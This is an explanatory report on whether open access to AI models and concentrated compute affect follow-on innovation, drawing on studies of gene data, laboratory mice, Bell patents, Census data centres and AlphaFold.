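# Does broad access to powerful AI tools speed up innovation? Evidence on open access and the concentration of compute

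## What access, innovation and compute mean here

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide who may use their models and on what terms. Some models are used only within the company that trained them, while others are free for anyone to download. Economists, computer scientists and governments disagree about how that choice affects innovation, and two questions are central to the disagreement. The first is whether broad access to advanced AI produces more follow-on innovation (new research, products or firms that build on an earlier tool or discovery) than limiting access to a few. The second is whether compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, gives a developer a more lasting advantage than better algorithms do.

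When a developer publishes a finished model, outsiders get the product of training but not the chips needed to train another. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. If compute determines who can build one, publishing today's model lets more people use it but doesn't change who can build the next. If methods matter more, openness could also help outsiders build new models, because methods spread through papers, code and people who change jobs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the more pessimistic possibility as a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. This loop is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence.

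### Levels of access

Several levels of access lie between closed and open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems announced from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels, which can be reduced to five for questions about innovation. The table shows what an outsider can do at each level. Fine-tuning, in the third column, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples.

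| Level | Use | Fine-tune | Inspect | Retrain from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No | No | No | No |
| Selected partners | Those the developer picks | By agreement | By agreement | No |
| Paid or free service | Anyone the provider accepts | Sometimes, with the provider's tools | Mostly inputs and outputs | No |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | The model's internals, but not its training data | No |
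| Full release with data and code | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Internals, data and training process | Yes, with enough compute |

Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were at first internal systems that outsiders could only read about. In 2019, OpenAI gradually released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Such limits can fail, as they did in 2022 when the weights of Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after the company first offered it as a hosted service.

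Many people can use an AI model without having a copy of it. They type into a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can change the model or cut a user off. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, or not at all. ChatGPT, the most familiar case of mass access to AI, runs on closed models, so wide access does not require open weights.

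An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public. Its data and training code may still be secret. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Researchers mainly gain a wider choice of experiments. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of work it identified, five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with others. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly needed them too, and only prompting did not. CSET chose the first group of papers because they needed weights, so its review is good evidence of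 which experiments closed models rule out, but not of how much extra research open weights bring about.

Access to a model varies in depth as well as in how many people have it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (send queries, read outputs), grey-box access (see some of the internals) and white-box access (see and alter everything, including the weights). It also describes letting outsiders run any process they like on a model without being able to copy its parameters. A developer could give that kind of access to ten laboratories while a billion people use the model only through a chat window.

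Full release adds the training data and code. A current example is Apertus, a family of language models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The release documented in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) includes checkpoints from the middle of training, data pipelines and training code, along with the finished models. The paper describes fully open models as increasingly rare and less capable than open-weight ones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires slightly less for AI. Its definition covers the parameters, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but developers may describe data they cannot share instead of publishing it.

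### Having the model and having the machines

A model whose weights are free to download still needs hardware to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it takes at least eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, at about $25,000 each, and twelve at the model's original precision with the longest inputs. Fine-tuning the whole model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about what forty H100s hold. A hosted service charged $5 to process a million tokens (word fragments) of input with the same model, so using someone else's server can easily be the better form of access for a small laboratory. Downloading the weights makes sense when the laboratory wants to alter the model, keep its data private or be sure that the same version will still exist next year. Small models need less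 hardware, and some run on a personal computer.

Building a model is far more expensive. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The larger of the first Apertus models had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) puts the figure at 6.74 × 10²⁴. It reports that the main run took around 6 million hours of chip time, and estimates that the training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Anyone may follow the published recipe, but few people have that many chips available for three months. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary open-source software, which assumes that people who can use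 a program can also improve it and pass it on.

Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly four hundred times the capacity of the Apertus cluster. OpenAI owned very little of that hardware and instead rented from cloud providers. Several of these were hyperscalers, the few companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that own very large fleets of data centres.

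### Where compute goes, and what can stand in for it

Training compute produces a model, and inference compute runs it for users. Experiment compute covers the work around a final training run, including small-scale trials, tests of new ideas, synthetic data and models that are never released. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

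The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small share of spending on research and training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, for two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that they assume, the main Apertus run would cost $9 million to $18 million, not counting experiments. This split affects how long a lead can last, because a follower who already knows which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments and catch up for less than the leader paid. Followers should then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't settle whether followers generally fit this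 pattern.

The case for spending so much on training rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and the amount of data, parameters and compute that went into it. Error falls smoothly as these grow, but with diminishing returns. Each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again, rather than adding the same amount. A company can therefore forecast roughly how much a larger training run will reduce error before paying for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argued that private companies had a near-monopoly on the largest models and therefore, if scaling laws held, probably on the most capable ones.

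Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improved training techniques and data quality as algorithmic progress, along with new algorithms. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a laboratory doubles its compute while better methods halve the amount needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. Estimating how much each contributed in real models requires a regression, and the estimate depends a good deal on the regression's assumptions.

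Developers can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They don't need the stronger model's weights, because a paid service supplies the outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models for distillation. Keeping a model closed therefore only partly protects the leader's investment.

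### Counting innovation

Nobody can observe innovation directly, so researchers count its traces, and every count has a characteristic way of going wrong.

Papers are the easiest measure of innovation to find, but they may record activity that has led to nothing usable. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, they found more basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown, but no sign so far of more early-stage drug development aimed at them. Citations are meant to correct for quality, but they favour crowded subjects. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found that scientists with more supercomputer time moved into newer and less popular topics, where their papers drew fewer citations although the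 journals were just as good. Patents appear late, since patent offices usually publish applications eighteen months after filing. They also miss most of what people give away, which is a serious flaw in a measure of open AI.

Counts of new firms often start from official filings. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) uses applications for US employer tax numbers as one of its sources. These appear almost at once, but they are an early signal, and some never lead to a business. Counts of product launches have a similar weakness. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on the website Product Hunt and finds that entry rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the increase came from people working alone, but they gained no ground among the top-ranked products.

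The number of derivative models, which people make by modifying an existing model, is perhaps the most tempting measure and the least reliable. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* gives more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Such totals count a compressed copy the same as a model that does something new. Records of which model came from which are also incomplete. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site are listed with the model they were derived from. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads there, according to figures in Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so the great majority of uploads can have had few users.

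### Three kinds of evidence

Any of these counts may rise after a release for unrelated reasons. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a new tool helps with one set of proteins but not another. Papers on the first set rise from 100 a year to 150, and papers on the second from 80 to 100. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tool added 50 papers a year. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 20 that the second set gained without the tool's help, which leaves 30.

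The subtraction is valid only if both sets would have gained the same number of papers without the tool. Researchers cannot check that directly, so they look at whether the two counts moved together in earlier years. The estimate can also be inflated when people switch from one set to the other. If the tool only draws ten papers a year from the second set to the first, the first count rises by ten, the second falls by ten, and the subtraction shows a gain of 20 even though total output has not changed.

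The conclusions a study can support about openness depend on what differs between the groups it compares. In some studies, the difference is access. Hill and Stein's is one of these, because AlphaFold's free database supplied structures for proteins that had none and added much less for proteins whose structures were already on record. Their study is strong evidence that supplying missing knowledge changes what scientists work on. It is weaker evidence for open release itself, because laboratories everywhere received the predictions at the same time, which leaves no comparison case where DeepMind shared them with only a few partners. Habibi (2025) studies release more directly in *Open Sourcing GPTs* and finds that opening an advanced language model led to more research activity. Habibi also finds that companies are less likely to open a model the further it is ahead of its rivals, so a simple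 comparison will tend to compare weaker open models with stronger closed ones.

Other studies compare groups that differ in their exposure to a tool everyone has. Bena and colleagues compare industries by how much of their work consists of tasks people already use generative AI for, and find 20% more startup formation in the more exposed industries after the tools became public. This design can show that a technology matters, and where, but it can't show the effect of a narrower release, because the less exposed industries could use ChatGPT from the same day as the rest.

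The remaining studies examine differences in access to compute. Boudou and McKeon used a US programme that allocates supercomputer time. A committee judged what each project needed, and a formula then cut the awards to fit the supply available that quarter. Scientists with equally demanding projects received different amounts for reasons that had little to do with merit. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traces 2,200 early computers across 184 American universities. Such studies can establish whether a shortage of computers holds researchers back. The evidence on the separate question of whether abundant compute keeps an AI company ahead is mostly observational. It covers how closely performance follows training compute and how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

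## Why wider access can speed or slow innovation, and what earlier research tools showed

Economists have studied access to research tools for decades, mostly through patents, laboratory animals and databases. Theory alone does not show whether wider access helps. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, sum up the models of how patents affect later inventions with the words "anything can happen". A patent on a tool may block the inventions that build on it, have no effect on them or even encourage them. Much depends on how easily the owner and potential users can reach a deal.

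### Why owners miss uses for their own tools

Inventors seldom know everything their tools are good for. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 article on general-purpose technologies covers the extreme case, inventions such as the transistor that are put to use in one industry after another. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, draw on that work to argue that researchers see different uses in the same idea, and that listing those uses beforehand may be very hard. An owner who picks a few partners will tend to pick people whose plans already make sense to the owner.

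A firm that needs someone else's research tool can, in principle, ask for a licence. Suppose the firm's product will cost 50 to develop and bring in 80. Any fee below 30 leaves both sides better off, so they should agree on one. Green and Scotchmer showed in 1995 that if such bargaining works well, every worthwhile project goes ahead, whoever owns the tool. But if the firm negotiates only after spending the 50, the owner can demand nearly all of the 80, and a firm that expects this won't start. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites a finding that companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of their licences before doing the research.

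Bargaining can fail in other ways too. The owner doesn't know what the project is worth and may ask too much. The firm has to explain its idea to get the licence, and the owner may then pursue the idea itself. A firm whose product needs tools from a dozen owners has to pay a dozen fees, each set without regard to the others. The owner can't simply do all the follow-on work in-house either, because ideas are scarce and the owner of a tool does not have all the ideas for using it, a point Williams takes from Suzanne Scotchmer's 1991 article "Standing on the Shoulders of Giants". When research is cumulative, each failed deal also prevents more than one project, because other work would have built on the missing one.

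### What the owner gives up

Someone has to pay to build the tool. Suppose that costs 100. If the owner keeps the tool closed and charges for it, the owner earns 130 and users get a surplus of 60 (benefits worth 60 more than they pay). If the owner opens it, the owner earns only 40, perhaps from support contracts, and users get a surplus of 200.

| | Owner earns | Users' surplus | Cost of building | Owner's profit | Net gain to society |
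|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 130 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Open | 40 | 200 | 100 | −60 | 140 |

Open release is worth 50 more to society than closed use, but the owner loses 60 on it. A company required to open the tool won't build it unless it gets at least 60 from elsewhere, such as a grant or another product that sells better when the tool is free. A company free to choose needs 90 in extra income to find open release equally attractive, because closed use would earn it a profit of 30. If a rule forces release without providing money, the tool isn't built, and society gets nothing instead of the 90 it would have had from closed use.

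The calculation changes once the tool exists, because the 100 has already been spent. Opening the tool then raises total benefits from 190 to 240. A government could pay the owner 90 to release it, and users would gain 140. Williams mentions this kind of arrangement, the patent buyout that Michael Kremer discussed in 1998. Forcing the owner to release the tool without payment brings the same immediate gain, but companies deciding whether to build the next tool will take that into account. Most research on access concerns tools that already existed, so it measures the increase in what users do with a tool much better than the effect on anyone's willingness to build one.

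### When everyone chases the same idea

Free access can also waste effort. Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that the holder of a broad patent can coordinate the work that follows. Without a patent, he argued, rival inventors race each other to the same improvement or hold off because they expect a race. Galasso and Schankerman combine this argument and the bargaining problem in a single model.

Two firms could each develop the same follow-on product at a cost of 60. The firms know whether the product will be worth 100 or 80, but the owner of the underlying tool does not. If both develop it, each has an even chance of getting the patent, so each firm's expected revenue is at most 50, which is less than the cost. With free access, a firm that invests is therefore betting that the other will stay out. In equilibrium, each invests with probability 0.8 if the product is worth 100 and 0.5 if it is worth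 80. The product is then developed 96% of the time at the higher value and 75% at the lower. At the higher value, both firms pay for the same work 64% of the time.

If the owner has a patent, it licenses one firm, so no other firm duplicates its work. But the owner must set a fee without knowing the product's value. The firm will accept a fee of 20 at either value, but a fee of 40 only if the product is worth 100. If the owner thinks the higher value has a 40% chance, asking for 40 would bring in 16 on average. It therefore asks for 20, and the product always appears, compared with 83% of the time under free access. If the owner thinks the chance is 60%, asking for 40 would bring in 24 on average. It therefore asks for 40, and the product appears only 60% of the time, compared with 88% under free access.

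Closed access therefore harms innovation when the owner is unsure what others could make with the tool, which is usually the case for general-purpose tools. When the value is obvious to everyone, the owner can set a fee that the firm will accept, and control may even help innovation.

### Withheld data and patented genes

Studies of earlier research tools are useful because many compare tools that became open with similar ones that did not. Williams found such a comparison in the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and from 1996 put its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm that started in 1998, published a draft genome in 2001. Celera controlled its data on each gene by contract until the public project had sequenced that gene too, as it had for all of them by 2003. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use them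 for non-commercial work, but nobody could pass them on, and companies that wanted to develop products from them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. It was public knowledge that the data would soon be free, but the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it", according to Celera's leader, Craig Venter.

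Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, 1,682 were covered by Celera's contracts for some time. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted genes with known medical value first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that the number of papers published on a gene each year rose once it left Celera's control.

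The most careful comparison involves only Celera's own genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon drew similar numbers of new papers each year, but several years later scientists still knew of fewer links between the 2003 genes and human traits or diseases. This pattern is consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of about a year of research. Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced follow-on research and products by 20 to 30% overall, but cautions that some scientists may have worked on other genes instead. To the extent that they did, total research fell by less.

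*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) suggests that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation. The study linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. Two methods that address this problem both supported the study's conclusion.

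The kind of restriction probably explains much of the difference. A patent application must describe the invention, so anyone can read the description, and the owner has to take action against people who use the invention without permission. Celera attached its conditions to the data themselves. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the contract let her share the data with her own graduate students. Williams also cites surveys in which biomedical researchers said they chose different projects when they couldn't get materials, data or software.

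### Getting the mouse, and keeping the results

DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use them needed costly licences, had to report to DuPont every year and faced claims on whatever they developed. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an end to these terms. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers afterwards only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

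Murray and colleagues tracked 2,171 kinds of engineered or naturally mutated mice, and the agreements covered 130 of them. Scientists announce each new mouse in an article, which later users of the mouse normally cite. In the 2009 draft, difference-in-differences estimates show that citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the rest. The gain was 22% in the early years and 43% later. Most of it came from newcomers. Citations from senior scientists who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of new subject keywords in the citing articles rose by 26%, but the number of familiar ones did not rise.

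Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain. Onco mice had been available from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but researchers needed a further licence if they moved towards applications. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 120% in basic-research journals, with no change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. Access to the mice seems to have mattered most for exploratory work, while freedom from the owner's claims seems to have mattered most for applied work. The 120% figure is rough, though, because the sample contained only 28 Cre-lox mice.

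Murray and colleagues believe that DuPont's terms had pushed researchers into other projects, so here too some of the later gain may come from scientists switching back from work on other mice. The keyword counts don't rule this out, because they record topics that were new to a particular mouse, not necessarily new to science.

### Who could not get a licence

If failed bargaining blocks follow-on work, opening a tool should matter most to people who are badly placed to bargain. Galasso and Schankerman tested this with patents that a court struck down. At the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a computer randomly assigns three judges to each patent case. Some judges voted against patents in 24% of their cases and others in as many as 76%, so a patent's survival depended partly on which judges were assigned. Across 1,357 decisions from 1983 to 2008, losing protection led to about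 50% more later patents citing the invention. Applicants still have to cite a relevant patent after a court has struck it down, so the count remains meaningful. The rise did not begin until two years after the ruling, which suggests that it reflects new research and not just publicity.

For most of these patents, however, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The increase came in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, where technology is complex and many different owners hold the patents a firm may need. Drugs, chemicals and mechanical inventions showed no effect. The increase also came entirely from small firms building on large firms' patents. The 50% average overstates the effect for ordinary patents, because few are valuable enough to fight over in an appeal court.

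A much broader release took place in 1956, when the Bell System, the dominant American telephone company, settled an antitrust suit. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents royalty-free. These made up 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, and most came from its research arm, Bell Labs. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that citations from other companies' patents rose by 17% over the next five years, or about 1,000 citations. They estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%. Large old companies increased theirs by only about 6%, presumably because they had already been able to get licences from Bell.

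None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the industry the suit was about. Bell's manufacturing subsidiary made more than 90% of American telephone equipment, and Bell's operating companies bought all of their equipment from it. They also refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could use Bell's inventions for free, but that was not enough because Bell also controlled access to customers. The published article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents of other companies and likewise reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

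### Access that costs money every year

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual firms and workers, which economists may analyse only in guarded rooms with a Census employee on site. They must also get their project approved, pass a security check and have their results reviewed before anything leaves the room. The number of these centres grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) followed 10,060 empirical economists and compared those whose institution gained a centre with those whose institution had none.

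A centre on campus more than doubled the use of the data, even though economists elsewhere could have travelled to a centre or found a co-author with access. It also raised the number of articles an economist published in leading journals by around 18%. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign that universities that gained a centre were already becoming more productive or hiring faster, so the gains probably didn't arise because centres went to universities that were already improving. The National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the centres, also wanted geographical balance, and Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

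The effect was stronger when Nagaraj and Tranchero weighted articles by citations, so shared data seems to have led to better work, not to a race for hasty or trivial results. Some economists who never entered a centre also benefited, either through colleagues who had or by building on papers that used the data. They moved towards related topics and methods. The 18% is a gain relative to other economists, and because leading journals print a limited number of articles, part of it may have displaced work by people without a centre.

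Running the network of centres costs more than $7 million a year, not counting set-up and rent, and few papers use the data so far. Nagaraj and Tranchero still calculate that opening more centres would be worth the money. Economists at less prestigious universities suffered most from having no centre nearby. The network shows that an owner can widen access considerably without letting anyone take away a copy, as long as someone keeps paying for supervision.

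### Did the owners stop building?

Much less is known about how far wider access discourages a technology's owner from innovating. Bell did reduce its own follow-on work after the 1956 settlement, but by less than other companies increased theirs. However, its response is a poor guide to what a company that depends on income from its inventions would do. Regulators set the return Bell could earn, so it had less to lose from giving patents away than an ordinary company would. The settlement also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, and Bell shifted its research toward that field.

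The evidence from mice is encouraging but limited. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Scientists make those mice with the techniques that DuPont controlled, so the result concerns research that uses existing techniques. It does not show whether a company would pay to develop another such technique if it expected to have to share it.

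The prospect of control may have done some good in Celera's case. The public project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, the project moved its date forward to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. If Celera entered the race because it expected to sell its data, the same prospect of control that led to restricted access to 1,682 genes also helped produce the whole genome sooner. Williams's estimate of a 20 to 30% loss excludes this benefit because it takes Celera's entry as given. However, Celera's restrictions also caused some duplication, because the public project had to resequence what Celera had already sequenced.

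Galasso and Schankerman state that striking down an existing patent differs from never granting one. Inventors who expect no patent may choose different projects, and small firms may find it harder to raise money, because patents help persuade investors. Their results and those from Bell suggest that opening the tools of large, established owners brings the most follow-on work. A rule for every toolmaker would also cover small firms. The court data show no measurable gain from openness in their case, and losing a patent may hurt them the most.

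### What carries over to AI models

AI models share the features that made access valuable in these cases, because nobody knows all their uses and many of the people with ideas for them are individuals or small firms. But the public can already use many closed models at a posted price, without negotiating a contract or explaining a business plan. Celera's commercial users and DuPont's academic users did not have that option. For people who only need a model's answers, publishing the weights of a model they can already rent should therefore add less than the older studies might suggest.

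Those studies are a better guide to models that a developer keeps for itself or a few partners. They also apply to work that involves altering or inspecting a model, since users of a closed service still need its owner's permission to do either. A start-up that builds its product on a rival's service may also still reveal a good deal about its idea to that rival.

The largest difference between these earlier tools and AI models is the cost of using them after release. Once Celera's genes were public, copying the data cost next to nothing. Cre-lox mice were available for a small fee, and Bell's patents carried no royalties, though people still had to pay for their own research. An open-weight model is cheap to copy and carries no owner's fee, but the hardware needed to run a large one is expensive. That expense is hardest on newcomers, who accounted for most of the gain in the mouse and Bell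 studies.

Newcomers can avoid part of this by renting, and competition between the companies that host open-weight models should hold prices down. For the largest models, the Census centres and the early university computers are closer precedents than the gene data, because someone has to keep paying for as long as the research continues.

Models also go out of date faster than the older tools did. A gene has to be sequenced accurately only once, but a developer must keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier. The owner of the tool that costs 100 therefore faces the same decision repeatedly. If openness cuts the income that pays for the next model, the damage could show up within a year or two, and a study of only how people use the current model would miss it.

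Bell's patents are the one older case that resembles releasing a method more than releasing a finished product. A licence let other companies make transistors as well as use them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to start, helped by people such as William Shockley who left Bell Labs and set up their own firms. Published weights are more like Celera's genes, while a published training method is closer to Bell's licences, though a start-up would still need the chips to use it.

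## What followed the free release of AlphaFold

Most users of AlphaFold 2 needed no expensive hardware, because Google DeepMind ran the model itself and put the results in a free database, where biologists can look up a protein and download its predicted shape. In that respect, the release was much like Celera's genes becoming public. Several teams have since measured what scientists did with AlphaFold's predictions.

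### What DeepMind released

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein report that biologists had solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the early 1970s, while databases held hundreds of millions of sequences.

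AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many organisms and uses statistical patterns to infer which amino acids lie close together once the chain has folded. It does not need the structure of a similar protein, and it gives each amino acid's predicted position a confidence score from 0 to 100. Since 1994, a competition held every two years has tested such programs on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold averaged almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged almost 90 in 2020. The judges had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

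In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, together with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a database of 365,000 predicted protein structures. It added another 560,000 that December. In July 2022 it extended the database to nearly every known protein, more than 200 million. Outside developers adapted the code into tools such as ColabFold, which lets people make new predictions on modest hardware.

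The release came close to a natural experiment because it was sudden and helped some research far more than other research. Few biologists had expected such accurate predictions, so few could have planned their projects around them. The predictions appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, which makes their early effects easier to separate from those of general-purpose AI tools. Research on proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved gained little from the predictions, so it can serve as a comparison group. There is no comparison group for the effect of free release itself, because everyone received the database at once.

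### Laboratories kept running experiments

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for experimental results, and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Deposits should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also did not turn to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since the average confidence score for the proteins they worked on fell by only one point.

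AlphaFold changed how researchers worked out protein structures. About three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and infer the protein's shape from how the rays scatter. The last step is faster with an approximate model to start from. Before 2021, researchers could get one only if somebody had already worked out the structure of a similar protein, usually one that shared at least 30% of its amino acids. AlphaFold supplied a starting model for almost any protein.

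Among proteins with no similar solved structure, the share that researchers solved from a starting model rose 21 percentage points, from just under half. The timing also suggests that AlphaFold caused the change. Before the release, researchers used starting models about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a solved relative than for proteins without one. The gap began to close only after the release, and by early 2024 it was below ten points.

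Biologists have good reasons to keep doing experiments. A prediction usually shows a protein in its default state, while an experiment can show it attached to a drug or in particular chemical conditions. Predictions also contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. But specialists, many of them tenured, may simply prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do. Leading journals still publish as many of their structures as before, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

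### More papers on newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein also studied research beyond the structures themselves, using a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. (A March 2026 draft rounds the sample to 600,000 and gives the share as under 7%.) The database's curators link each protein to papers about it. Hill and Stein excluded papers that report a structure, then compared how the number of other papers changed for proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold.

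After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, the gap exceeded 35% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often by then, so the predictions probably caused at least part of the shift. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had spent years trying to find out how zebrafish sperm and eggs fuse. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody had known. Pauli's team then guessed that this protein joins two others to recognise the egg, and confirmed it in the laboratory.

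Interest in unsolved proteins was already growing slowly before 2021, but Hill and Stein still find a clear break after adjusting for that trend. A bigger limitation is that their estimate only compares unsolved proteins with solved ones, so it cannot show whether biologists did more research in total. The regression in their March draft implies that the number of papers on record fell for both groups after the release, by about 40% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones. The headline increase is the difference between these two declines. Curators take time to add recent papers, which probably explains much of the fall.

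A fairly small shift of research from solved to unsolved proteins could produce this increase. Before the release, a solved protein attracted about ten times as many papers as an unsolved one, but there were so many more unsolved proteins that the two groups drew similar totals. If scientists wrote 80 papers a year on solved proteins and 92 on unsolved ones, moving nine papers from the first group to the second would give research on unsolved proteins a relative gain of 24% without any additional papers. Some of the actual increase may well be new work, but the study provides much stronger evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research than that it increased the amount.

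### Why drug research has not clearly changed

Hill and Stein found no statistically significant increase in tests of whether small molecules bind to previously unsolved proteins in the three years after the free release of AlphaFold. These tests, which are recorded in a public database, are an early step in finding a drug. Andrei Lupas, one of the judges of the 2020 competition, had said of AlphaFold 2, "This will change medicine." Hill and Stein looked at the tests because protein structures had helped drug development before. For example, the first crystal structure of an HIV enzyme, released in 1989, was essential for developing some of the earliest inhibitors of that enzyme.

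For early drug research, the March draft estimates a rise of 21%, almost as large as the 23% for basic research, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of more than 50%. Only 1% of the proteins in the sample had any recorded test, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. AlphaFold may have shifted early drug research as much as it shifted basic research, or not at all.

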